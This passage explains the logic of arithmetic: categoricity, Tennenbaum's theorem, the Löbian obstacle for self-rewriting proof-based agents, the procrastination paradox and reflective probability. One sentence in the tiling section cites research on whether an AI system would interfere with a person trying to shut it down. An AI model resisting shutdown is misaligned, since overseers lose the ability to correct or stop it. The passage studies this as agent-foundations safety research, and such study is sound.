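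But if the doubter uses first-order model theory to argue that nobody has a definite idea of "finite", the argument itself relies on that idea. Button and Walsh relay the point that first-order formulas can have any finite length but can't be infinite, so even describing first-order logic requires the notion of "finite". The philosopher Stewart Shapiro reasons in the opposite direction. Mathematicians evidently do talk about one structure of numbers, and first-order logic can't account for this, so they must have some grasp of a stronger logic. This inference is reasonable for anyone who accepts the starting point, but it doesn't explain how people come by the stronger logic.

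### No proof procedure reaches every consequence

A computer can check second-order proofs under any fixed set of mechanical rules, so Landsburg's claim that no computer can check them is too strong. But no such set of correct rules proves everything that follows from PA² in all its full models. The arithmetical consequences of PA² are exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and a program that could list them all could also decide which machines halt, which no program can do.

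An AI system that reasons from PA² can therefore use only some of its consequences, the ones its rules yield. These still go beyond PA. For instance, the usual rules let PA² prove Con(PA), though first-order set theory proves more about numbers than PA² does. But no rules supply the guarantee from Dedekind's theorem that there are no extra numbers.

The same limit applies to any logic in which finite proofs capture every consequence. Button explains that such a logic is compact, for the same reason that first-order logic is. The argument with c then produces a nonstandard number. So if a logic is strong enough to single out the ordinary numbers, finite proofs cannot capture all its consequences.

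Button and Walsh consider several ways to single out the ordinary numbers using something weaker than full second-order logic. One is to add a symbol for "there are finitely many". Another is to allow an infinitely long axiom saying that everything is 0, or S0, or SS0, and so on. Either addition makes arithmetic categorical. But understanding the symbol requires already knowing what "finitely many" means, and understanding the axiom requires knowing how the "and so on" continues.

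### Proving agreement inside the theory

Some philosophers have looked for a form of Dedekind's theorem that doesn't mention models at all. Charles Parsons imagines two people, Kurt and Michael, who each do arithmetic with their own words for "number", "zero" and "successor". Could they be talking about differently structured numbers? The axioms of PA² are few enough to join into a single formula, PA(N, 0, S), where N stands for "is a number". Using subscripts for the two vocabularies, one can prove this by the ordinary rules of second-order logic:

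If PA(N₁, 0₁, S₁) and PA(N₂, 0₂, S₂) both hold, then some one-to-one pairing of the N₁s with the N₂s matches 0₁ with 0₂ and successors with successors.

The proof pairs off the numbers much as Dedekind's does. But the result is a theorem in the language Kurt and Michael already speak, and it isn't about models, so nobody has to choose between full and Henkin models to prove it. Logicians call this result internal categoricity. Halbach and Horsten describe a version by the philosopher Vann McGee that avoids most of the apparatus of second-order logic. It treats induction as an open-ended rule that applies to any vocabulary anyone adds to the language, so if Kurt learns Michael's words, he can use them in his own inductions.

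In Button's example, Solange asserts that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and Tristan denies it. Internal categoricity implies that they can't each be right about their own numbers, because the pairing would carry the truth of the sentence from Solange's numbers to Tristan's. For every arithmetical sentence φ, second-order logic proves that either φ holds of everything that satisfies the axioms, or its negation does. Button concludes that every arithmetical question has a definite answer, even though the theory doesn't prove all the answers.

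The internal theorem settles less than Dedekind's theorem was meant to. Button and Walsh insist that a theorem that doesn't mention sentences or models can't explain how words come to refer to one structure. It can show that Kurt and Michael share a subject, but not which one. The theorem is still true in a Henkin model with extra numbers, because every structure in the stock that satisfies the axioms contains matching extra numbers. If two people both added the sentence "PA² is inconsistent" to their axioms, they could use the theorem to prove that their numbers correspond, but both would be wrong about which proofs exist.

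The theorem also assumes that the two people share a logic. Kurt must be entitled to suppose that Michael accepts induction for Kurt's words as well as Michael's own. The philosopher Hartry Field has questioned this assumption. Button grants that he has no guarantee of a shared logical language, but he finds it hard to imagine what could count against one if both people accept all the same rules of proof.

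McGee proved a similar result for set theory, assuming that both speakers use "everything" to mean absolutely everything. In *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?*, Väänänen (2012) uses internal categoricity to compare second-order logic and set theory as foundations for mathematics, and finds it very difficult to see any real difference between them. That supports Landsburg's complaint that second-order logic brings set theory with it. It also suggests that choosing set theory openly would not avoid the problem.

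### Why nobody can compute with nonstandard numbers

A different proposal starts from the fact that people can add. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no countable nonstandard model of PA has computable addition or computable multiplication. We can label the objects of a countable model with ordinary numbers, so that addition in the model takes two labels to a third. A program can compute this operation for the standard model under some labeling, but not for a nonstandard model under any labeling.

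*Tennenbaum's Theorem* (Smith, 2011) gives a proof for addition. Its main idea is that a single nonstandard number can store an answer that no program could compute. A slightly simplified version starts by numbering all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and running each one on its own number. Let A be the set of programs that halt with output 0, and B the set that halt with output 1.

1. No program can separate A from B, that is, always halt and answer 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B. Suppose program s did, and run it on s. If it answers 1, then s is in B and the answer should have been 0. If it answers 0, then s is in A and the answer should have been 1.
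2. Let p₀ = 2, p₁ = 3, p₂ = 5 and so on through the primes. PA proves that for every bound b there is a number a that records what happens up to b: for each e below b, pₑ divides a exactly when program e outputs 0 within b steps. For an ordinary b, we get a by multiplying together the primes of the programs in question.
3. In a nonstandard model, choose a nonstandard b. Every ordinary e is below b, and every program that really halts does so within b steps. So pₑ divides a for every e in A. It doesn't divide a for any e in B, because those programs output 1 instead.
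4. Now suppose some program computes addition in the model. To find out whether 3 divides a, we go through the labels until we find a c for which a equals c + c + c, c + c + c + 1 or c + c + c + 2. The search must end, because PA proves that one can always divide by 3 with a remainder of 0, 1 or 2. The same method works for every pₑ, so we could decide for each e whether pₑ divides a. That would separate A from B, which step 1 excludes.

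Smith notes that a variant of the argument works for multiplication, but that in some nonstandard models a program can compute which of two numbers is greater. So no computer could carry out arithmetic in a nonstandard model, though computers can carry out the unintended solutions that AI systems find.

### Does the practice of computing fix the numbers?

Halbach and Horsten use Tennenbaum's theorem to explain how people can talk about the standard model. They argue that numbers are things we can calculate with, so objects whose sum we couldn't find even in principle would not be numbers. The operations of an intended model must therefore be computable. Since the model also satisfies the axioms of PA, by the theorem it must be the standard model.

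Halbach and Horsten explain "computable" in terms of the everyday ability to follow a procedure for manipulating symbols, as children do when they learn long addition. Using the mathematical definition here would be circular, because it is usually about functions on the natural numbers. To connect the everyday ability with Tennenbaum's theorem, they need Church's thesis, that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by following rules.

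They also point out a difficulty with symbols. If numbers are distinct from numerals, we have to know that every number has a numeral, which is as hard as knowing that there are no extra numbers. They therefore propose that an intended model is a system of numerals with computable operations that satisfies the axioms of PA. Roman and decimal numerals both qualify, and arithmetic is about the structure they share. Many readers will find it odd that arithmetic should be about notation, but on this proposal a person doing arithmetic has to be able to add and doesn't need any idea of "all collections of numbers".

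Computation alone can't single out the ordinary numbers. If we add one extra object a and let every sum involving a equal a, addition is still easy to compute, and we need induction to exclude the resulting structure. Horsten, in *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen*, therefore credits both what we assert about numbers and our ability to compute with singling them out. Carrara, Martino and Plebani (2016) describe these as a "know-that" and a "know-how" component of arithmetical practice.

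Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum’s Theorem*, accept the theorem and the argument built on it, but deny that either could help anyone who really doubts that we have the standard model in mind. A function is computable if a machine always produces its value after some finite number of steps, so someone unsure what "finite" singles out will be equally unsure what "computable" does. A person whose "finite" included nonstandard numbers could say that the ordinary method of addition always halts with the right answer in a nonstandard model, because PA proves that it does.

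Button and Smith compare the argument with one that would convince nobody. A model of PA is provably standard if each of its numbers has only finitely many numbers below it. We can count backwards, and we take it that counting down from any number comes to an end, so our numbers must be standard. This argument obviously assumes the notion in question, and Button and Smith think the appeal to computing does too, though less visibly.

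Appealing to everyday practice doesn't remove the assumption. People have only added fairly small numbers. Saying that they could in principle add any two numbers means that they would do so given enough time, and "enough time" means any finite number of steps. This problem differs from the familiar worry that a person's past sums fit several different rules for future sums. Here all parties accept PA, which settles every sum of particular ordinary numbers, so the rival interpretations agree on those sums.

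Halbach and Horsten partly answer this by saying that the person adding doesn't need the concept of finiteness, because only the observer who explains the person's ability uses it. This fairly describes what an observer who already understands "finite" can say about somebody else, but it doesn't help an observer who doubts their own understanding.

Button and Smith don't think the simple form of that doubt is a good one. The doubter treats all mathematics as an uninterpreted language, yet describes its rival interpretations using model theory, which is itself mathematics. A more careful doubter could drop the appeal to nonstandard models and ask how people manage to refer to any abstract object at all. They think that is a real question, but that no further theorem about models will answer it.

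## What happens when an agent acts on a theory that is false of the ordinary numbers?

Suppose an AI system takes an action only when a formal proof shows that the action is safe. If the system has the proof, it can check every line, and if the axioms are true, so is the conclusion. But sometimes the system may have only a proof that a safety proof exists, for instance because another program acts only after finding one. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) proves of every sentence that PA proves it. An agent that used this theory and accepted "PA proves that this action is safe" as sufficient would therefore approve any action.

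No designer would deliberately choose a theory that is false of the ordinary numbers. But an agent that builds or rewrites other agents has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, and some attempts to justify doing so led to theories that are consistent but false.

### An agent that checks proofs before it acts

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an idealised agent that makes an observation o and then chooses an action a. The agent has a definition of EU(o, a), the expected utility of the action, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how good its results are likely to be. It also has two components:

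- The fallback policy is a simple rule that gives a default action for each observation, such as doing nothing.
- The suggester is a clever program that nobody fully trusts. It can propose another action, but it has to supply a formal proof that EU(o, proposed action) ≥ EU(o, fallback action).

The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares call the inequality the target theorem and the design a suggester-verifier architecture. As long as the theorems of the agent's theory are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however unreliable the suggester is.

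An action can include rewriting the agent's own code. Fallenstein and Soares treat later versions of the agent as part of the environment, so the agent needs a proof before it creates one, as it would before moving a robot arm. Suppose the suggester proposes a successor of the same design, with its own suggester and fallback policy. The agent can prove the target theorem if it can prove that

1. the successor's fallback policy would do at least as well as the agent's present fallback action, and
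2. whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the successor's fallback policy.

The first claim depends on the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent can prove it. For the second claim, the agent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will either follow its fallback policy or have a proof that its chosen action is at least as good. The agent also needs the premise that if the successor's theory proves an action is at least as good, then it is.

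The agent can't check the successor's proof in advance, because the successor hasn't made its observation yet. It could run the successor on every possible observation, but then it would have to do all of the successor's thinking itself. The designers faced the same problem when they built the first agent, and they relied on their belief that the agent's theory proves only truths. The agent would have to prove something similar about its successor's theory.

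*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, argues for requiring proofs because small risks accumulate over repeated rewrites. If each rewrite carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, a hundred rewrites would carry a 63% chance. Proofs avoid this accumulation because they can fail only if the axioms are false, and true axioms stay true at every step. The argument therefore assumes that the axioms are true, not merely consistent.

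### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Let T now stand for the agent's theory, and write Prov_T(X) for "some number encodes a T-proof of X". As a shorthand, one theory trusts another about X if it proves "if the other theory proves X, then X". The simplest plan is for the successor to use T as well. T would then have to trust itself, which means proving

Prov_T(X) → X

for every relevant sentence X. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that this almost never works. By Löb's theorem, if T contains PA, a mechanical procedure can recognise its axioms, and T proves Prov_T(X) → X, then T already proves X.

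The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose T proves Prov_T(X) → X. If we add ¬X to T as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves that T does not prove X.
2. T fails to prove X exactly when T + ¬X is consistent, and PA proves this equivalence. So T + ¬X proves its own consistency.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬X is inconsistent. So T proves X.

By Löb's theorem, a theory T proves "if T proves X, then X" only when it already proves X. If X is 0 = 1, this implication amounts to Con(T), which a consistent T does not prove. The agent needs T to prove the implication for sentences of the form "this action is at least as good as the fallback action". If T did so for all such sentences, it would also prove the sentences themselves. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, T would then prove that the fallback policy is the worst possible policy.

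If the agent and its successor both use ZFC, the argument for the successor fails. The agent cannot use the argument that persuaded its designers to justify even a successor with the same design as its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on. Such a machine cannot prove that a successor with the same theory is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares found a second difficulty. If the machine carries on, it remains a Gödel machine, and it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent machine might accept a faulty justification for any policy, including the best possible one, so the machine cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

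### A button that nobody presses

The Löbian obstacle looks like excessive caution, but removing it carelessly leads to a worse problem. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, an agent wants a certain button pressed at some time and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. If the agent trusts its later self's proofs, it can reason as follows:

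1. Suppose I do nothing now. At the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that a press will come later even if I do nothing.
2. If I press it then, my goal is achieved.
3. If I have a proof instead, then what it proves is true, so a press will come later.
4. Either way a press will come, so I may as well do nothing now.

The agent does nothing, and since the same argument applies at every later step, it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who always plans to start work later.

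In the formal version, pressing the button has utility 1 and is the fallback action. Doing nothing has whatever utility the choice at the next time step will have. An agent that uses ZFC can't take the third step of the argument, so it finds no proof that doing nothing is as good, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox, and they require that any remedy not bring the paradox back.

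*Naturalistic trust among AIs* tells the same story about people. A mathematician says she has proved a theorem, citing her thesis advisor's proof of it. That proof cites the advisor's own advisor, and so on without end. Infinitely many people have each "proved" the theorem, but nobody has given a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on somebody else's proof.

A theory that trusts itself about everything is inconsistent, so it isn't surprising that an agent using one makes bad decisions. The paradox is harder to dismiss if every theory involved is consistent.

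### Why an endless chain of trust is false

Löb's theorem doesn't stop a theory from trusting a different theory, which trusts a third, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described an infinite sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ … of theories extending PA, in which each theory trusts the next about everything. For every formula φ, Tₙ proves

∀x (Prov_Tₙ₊₁(φ(x)) → φ(x))

Here, "Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound" means that Tₙ proves every sentence in this list, one for each φ, because no formula of arithmetic can directly express that a theory is sound. The theories in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sequence are all consistent. An agent that uses T₀ could build a successor that uses T₁, which could build one that uses T₂, and so on indefinitely.

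Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong then proved that if each theory in an infinite sequence of theories extending PA proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. Yudkowsky wrote up the result as *The Procrastination Paradox*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, lists the write-up among the notes from its December 2013 workshop in *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

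One can prove the theorem with a row of agents and a button. Agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent will. (These agents are idealised, since no program can always tell what a theory fails to prove.) Let L(n) be the sentence "some agent after n presses the button". Written out, L(n) has to refer to itself, which Gödel's method allows:

L(n) ↔ there is a k > n such that Tₖ does not prove L(k)

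We now reason inside Tₙ:

1. Suppose L(n) is false, so no agent after n presses the button.
2. Then agent n + 1 does not press it, which means that Tₙ₊₁ proves L(n + 1).
3. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so L(n + 1) is true, and some agent after n + 1 presses the button.
4. That agent also comes after n, so L(n) is true after all. This contradicts the supposition.

So Tₙ proves L(n). The argument works for every ordinary number n, so every agent has its proof and none presses the button. L(n) is therefore false for every n. Since each theory in the sequence proves a false sentence, the ordinary numbers are not a model of any of them.

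The theories are also omega-inconsistent. T₀ proves that some agent after 0 presses the button. But T₁ proves L(1), and PA can confirm this by checking the proof, so T₀ proves that agent 1 does not press it. T₀ proves the same for agent 2, agent 3, and each particular agent after that. So in any model of T₀, only an agent with a nonstandard number can press the button.

One argument for requiring proofs is that risk repeats with every rewrite, and true axioms keep errors from building up over many rewrites. False axioms remove this advantage. Here all the agents make the same mistake, even though each checks its proof correctly and none ever finds a contradiction.

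### Which sequences does the theorem cover?

Later discussion of the theorem showed that its proof assumes some formula of arithmetic defines the sequence of theories, because L(n) refers to Tₖ for a variable k. The argument above for omega-inconsistency also requires that a program can work out which theory is the k-th. There are sequences that no formula defines, and the proof does not apply to them. This exception is little help to an AI system, which has to write its successor's theory into the successor's code.

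The proof uses trust only about L(n + 1), which has the form "there is a k such that for all p …", where p ranges over possible proofs of L(k) and the rest is checkable by calculation. So it rules out even trust limited to sentences of this form. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) treat the general case in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. They call a theory 2-consistent if it stays consistent when we add any true sentence of the form "for all x there is a y such that …", with the rest checkable. For theories that contain PA, this is equivalent to having no false theorems of the form "there is an x such that for all y …". They cite an earlier result of Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent.

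A 1-consistent theory never proves that a number with some checkable property exists when none does. Łełyk and Walsh report that a program can list an infinite sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 1-consistent.

The logicians Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked whether slightly less computable sequences could escape the result about 2-consistency. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. If the formula describes each theory by its axioms, a suitable sequence exists. A program can eventually reject any sentence that isn't an axiom of the n-th theory, but it has no general way to confirm one that is. If the formula has to pick out a single program for each theory, the formula must be even more complicated. A designer couldn't simply install one of these sequences, because an agent would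 have no general method for working out its successor's axioms from the definition.

### A limited number of rewrites

The simplest remedy for proof-based agents is a descending sequence of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. An agent that uses T₇ can justify a successor that uses T₆, which can justify one that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀. These theories are all consistent if ZFC is consistent with the standard further axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal (a very large infinite number) exists.

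The drawback is that the agent can rewrite itself only seven times. Starting with a stronger theory allows more rewrites, but each successor still has a weaker theory than the agent that built it, and the last one can't justify a successor in this way. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this satisfactory, though they think it may lead to something better.

The hierarchy avoids the procrastination paradox. If the agents keep putting off pressing the button, the agent that uses T₀ presses it because it has no successor's proof to rely on. According to a comment on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the paradox needs a chain of successors that never has to end. A finite universe would therefore also prevent it. Another commenter asks whether endlessly deferring to successors could lead to bad actions in any real, finite setting.

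An agent that knows its deadline seems to press the button eventually, because at the last possible step it can't prove that a later self will. But this depends on the agent's theory including the deadline. If its formal description of the world has time going on forever, the agent can still prove at every step that a later self will press the button, even though the actual world will end first.

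### An endless chain with limited trust

A sequence can be infinite and sound if each theory trusts the next only about some sentences. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes such a sequence, found in joint work with Paul Christiano. Each theory is PA plus one axiom:

Tₙ = PA + "if n does not encode a ZFC-proof of a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

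Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* gives an argument by Will Sawin that a definition of this type picks out exactly one sequence, even though the definition looks circular because each theory mentions the next.

If ZFC is consistent, no number encodes a ZFC-proof of a contradiction. PA confirms this for each particular n by calculation, and so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The odd condition about ZFC is there to make the theories themselves consistent, which Fallenstein proves as follows:

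1. Work in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a ZFC-proof of a contradiction.
2. The extra axiom of Tₙ then adds nothing, so Tₙ proves the same sentences as PA. Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA + Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
3. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Equivalently, it proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
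4. Now leave ZFC, and suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC could confirm this by calculation and would therefore prove its own consistency, which would make ZFC inconsistent.

If ZFC is consistent, then T₀ is consistent. The consistency of the other theories follows by induction. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so Tₙ would be inconsistent too. Since every Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the extra axiom of each Tₙ is true, so all the theories are sound.

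Each theory proves something that the next one can't. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. An agent that starts with one of these later theories can therefore have any number of successors without any loss of strength by that measure.

If we replace consistency with full trust in this definition, the same argument shows that the new theories are consistent. Łełyk and Walsh credit the technique to the logician Albert Visser, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used a similar proof for their own sequence. But the button argument now applies, so the theories are false. PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, then every theory in the sequence trusts the next, and so no agent ever presses the button. T₀ proves that some agent does press it, so it also proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent.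 In any model of T₀, a nonstandard number encodes a ZFC-proof of a contradiction. The theory indexed by that number adds nothing to PA, so the chain of trust ends there.

### "Never", "eventually" and discounted reward

Each of Fallenstein's theories proves only that the next theory is consistent, but this is enough to justify trusting the next theory on claims of the form "at every time t, such-and-such holds", where a calculation settles each case. If Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it proves no false claim of this form, because it would also prove the counterexample by calculation and so contradict itself. PA proves this implication, and Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ proves that every claim of this form provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true.

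Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world", which means that for every time t, the world has not been destroyed before t. If the world is computable, a finite calculation settles each case. An agent with this goal can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on indefinitely, without any of them relying on a false axiom.

The reasoning does not carry over to the claim "at some time, somebody presses the button". A consistent theory can prove a false claim of this form, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does, so knowing that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent doesn't justify trusting it when it proves that somebody presses the button.

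Fallenstein and Soares extend the limited trust to some goals that involve success as well as safety. Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and later rewards count for less, with weights that add up to a finite total. Comparing two actions seems to require adding up infinitely many rewards. But the claim that action a is at least as good as the fallback action is equivalent to this:

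For all times s and s′, the weighted reward from action a up to s, plus all the weight remaining after s, is at least the weighted reward from the fallback action up to s′.

The left side is the most that a could still achieve, and the right side is what the fallback action has already earned. If a is really worse, some pair of finite times will show it. For example, suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Pressing the button now earns a reward of 1 at the first step, which is worth 1/2. After two steps, an agent that has done nothing has earned 0, and the remaining weight is 1/4, so it can no longer catch up. If the rewards, the weights and the total weight are all computable fractions, the claim has the "at every time" form, and Fallenstein's theories trust each other about it.

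The drawback of discounting is that it changes the agent's goal. The original agent didn't care when somebody pressed the button, but a discounting agent gives almost no value to a press in the distant future. Weights that add up to a finite total can't express the view that success in a million years is as good as success today.

The sequence of 1-consistent theories that Łełyk and Walsh report goes further than Fallenstein's, because its theories trust each other about "at some time" claims, as long as a calculation can settle each case. Suppose each agent has a fixed time limit and presses unless it finds, within that limit, a proof that a later agent will press. A calculation can then settle whether any given agent presses. By the reasoning of the button argument, every theory in the sequence still proves that a later agent will press. Since the theories are 1-consistent, this is true,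 and some agent does press. That agent presses because it ran out of time to find a proof, so the proofs must eventually become too long for the agents' limits. Trust about a single future event is therefore compatible with an endless chain.

A goal such as "reach a safe state at some time and stay in it forever" is harder. It has the form "there is a time such that for all later times …". No computable infinite sequence of theories exists in which each theory is right about all claims of this form and also proves that the next theory is right about them.

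### What the idealised agents are for

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes its subject as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The announcement compares the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description doesn't provide a chess program, but someone who couldn't write it would be confused about chess. Fallenstein and Soares add that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about a successor's source code.

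A critic in the discussion below the announcement doubted that this way of formalising self-improvement was more relevant than many others, since one could equally well treat a self-improving AI as a national economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions. The reply was that any precise starting point is useful because it lets people state exactly what it fails to cover. The button example partly supports this reply, because its informal version mentions no particular theory and needs only an agent that trusts its later self's conclusions. But the precise limits on this trust, such as the difference between 1-consistency and 2-consistency, are facts about proofs in arithmetic, and they may not apply to an AI system that reasons in some other way.

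More recently, Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, has studied tiling, in which agents approve successors like themselves, and has tried to connect it with practical questions, such as whether an AI system would prefer to interfere with a person trying to shut it down. That question can be framed as whether the system trusts people. Demski writes that tiling theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice. Most of them concern agents that reason by logical proof, and Demski cites Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

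## Does an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs avoid the problem?

Since Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, an agent that gives each sentence a probability might be able to trust its own judgements without contradicting itself. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a draft describing a consistent way to do this. But any agent that meets their conditions gives probability zero to the standard model of the natural numbers.

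### Probabilities for sentences about probabilities

The draft addresses a general form of Tarski's theorem. No consistent theory that contains PA can have a predicate True for which it proves "True(φ) if and only if φ" for every sentence φ of its own language. If it did, the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", would be true exactly when it wasn't. The draft, which MIRI quotes in its announcement, describes two usual responses. One is to discuss the truths of a language only in a different, richer language. The other is to let some sentences be neither true nor false, but then many harmless self-referential sentences also lose their truth values. Christiano and his co-authors instead replace the truth predicate with a probability. MIRI calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

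Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent gives to φ. The agent's language also has a symbol Pr, which is meant to stand for P, so the agent can consider sentences such as "Pr(φ) is less than 1/2". Christiano and his co-authors impose two conditions:

- **Coherence.** Theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). This amounts to spreading a total weight of 1 over the models of the theory and letting P(φ) be the weight of the models in which φ is true.
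- **Reflection.** If a < P(φ) < b, where a and b are fractions, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

By the reflection condition, the agent knows its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but it need not know them exactly. Suppose a sentence S says "my probability is less than 0.3". If P(S) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of this, and therefore certain of S, so P(S) would be 1. If P(S) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that S is false, so P(S) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(S) is exactly 0.3. The agent is certain that P(S) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it assigns only a 30% probability to P(S) being below 0.3. An agent certain of the exact value would conclude that S is false and give it probability 0.

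The proof that such a P exists pairs each coherent assignment Q with all the coherent assignments that are right about Q to any number of decimal places. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, guarantees that some assignment is paired with itself. The proof doesn't provide a way to compute this assignment.

The agent also can't be certain of everything that is true of P. The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* gives an example. P is coherent and satisfies the inner reflection principle, but the agent assigns probability zero to the general statement that P does both.

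Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, prove a limit that resembles the Löbian obstacle. They consider theories that contain basic laws of probability and a rule that whenever the theory proves φ, it also proves that φ has probability 1. No consistent theory S of this type proves, for every φ, "if S proves φ, then φ has probability 1". Their proof uses a sentence which states that S proves it and that its probability is not 1. If S proved all these implications, it would refute this sentence and so prove that its probability is 0. S would then prove that the sentence is not provable in S, since otherwise its probability would be 1. But a theory that proves that some sentence is unprovable in it also proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent S.

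### Why the ordinary numbers get probability zero

Fallenstein proved that every coherent assignment that satisfies the reflection condition gives probability zero to the models whose numbers are standard. The proof uses a sentence G that says "my probability is less than 1":

1. Suppose P(G) is less than 1. By reflection, the agent is certain that Pr(G) is less than 1. But that is what G says, so P(G) is 1 after all. The supposition is therefore false, and P(G) = 1.
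2. Since P(G) is greater than 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, reflection makes the agent certain of each of the sentences "Pr(G) > 1/2", "Pr(G) > 2/3", "Pr(G) > 3/4" and so on.
3. For each of these sentences, the models in which it is false have total weight zero, and so do the models in which G is false. Put together, this infinite list of exceptions still has weight zero. So with probability 1, G and all the other sentences are true at once.
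4. In a model where they are all true, Pr(G) is less than 1, but the difference is smaller than every ordinary fraction. The theory proves that every positive quantity is greater than 1/N for some number N. In this model, such an N must be greater than every ordinary number, so the model is nonstandard.

The actual value of P(G) is 1, so G is false, yet the agent is certain of it. The agent's beliefs also resemble an omega-inconsistent theory, because the agent is certain that Pr(G) falls short of 1 by at least 1/N for some N, but for each particular N it is certain that the shortfall is less than 1/N.

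This error need not affect ordinary arithmetic. The existence proof works for any consistent starting theory, including the set of all true sentences of arithmetic. If the agent starts from that set, it gives Con(PA) probability 1, provided PA is consistent, and all of its false certainties involve the symbol Pr. Likewise, PA with the extra constant c was omega-inconsistent but proved nothing false about the ordinary numbers.

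### The role of countable additivity

Step 3 relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of non-overlapping possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finite lists. For example, it allows a lottery with one ticket for each ordinary number, where each ticket has probability zero of winning but some ticket is certain to win.

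If we require only finite additivity, we can spread the weight over standard structures alone. Start from a theory that contains everything true in all structures where the numbers are standard and Pr is an ordinary function. Take a coherent, reflective P for this theory, and give weight P(φ) to the set of standard structures in which φ is true. Finite additivity and the reflection condition still hold. But we can no longer conclude that infinitely many sentences are all true together with weight 1 just because each has weight 1. For example, G has weight 1, and so does each sentence "Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n", but no standard structure makes all of them true.

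This changes only how we describe the agent. Each sentence has the same probability as before, so the agent would accept the same bets and is still certain of G.

Cieśliński and colleagues write additivity into the agent's theory as an axiom about Pr. Under this axiom, for any property φ, the probability of "some number has φ" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "at least one number from 0 to n has φ". The resulting theory is consistent and its purely mathematical theorems are true, but it is omega-inconsistent, which they consider "almost as bad as full inconsistency". They recommend the version without the axiom, which is true of the standard numbers. But that version limits what the agent can know about its own probabilities, because it becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom "if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1".

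One could instead impose the limit rule from outside, as a condition on the agent's probabilities for sentences of arithmetic. Logicians call this the Gaifman condition. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that it is far too strong, because any probability assignment over PA that satisfies it must give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Their proof works up from simple sentences to complex ones. PA already settles the sentences that a calculation can check. If "some number has φ" is true, then a particular number has φ. That instance has probability 1 by the previous stage, so the whole sentence does too. If the sentence is false, every instance has probability 0, so the limit rule gives the sentence probability 0.

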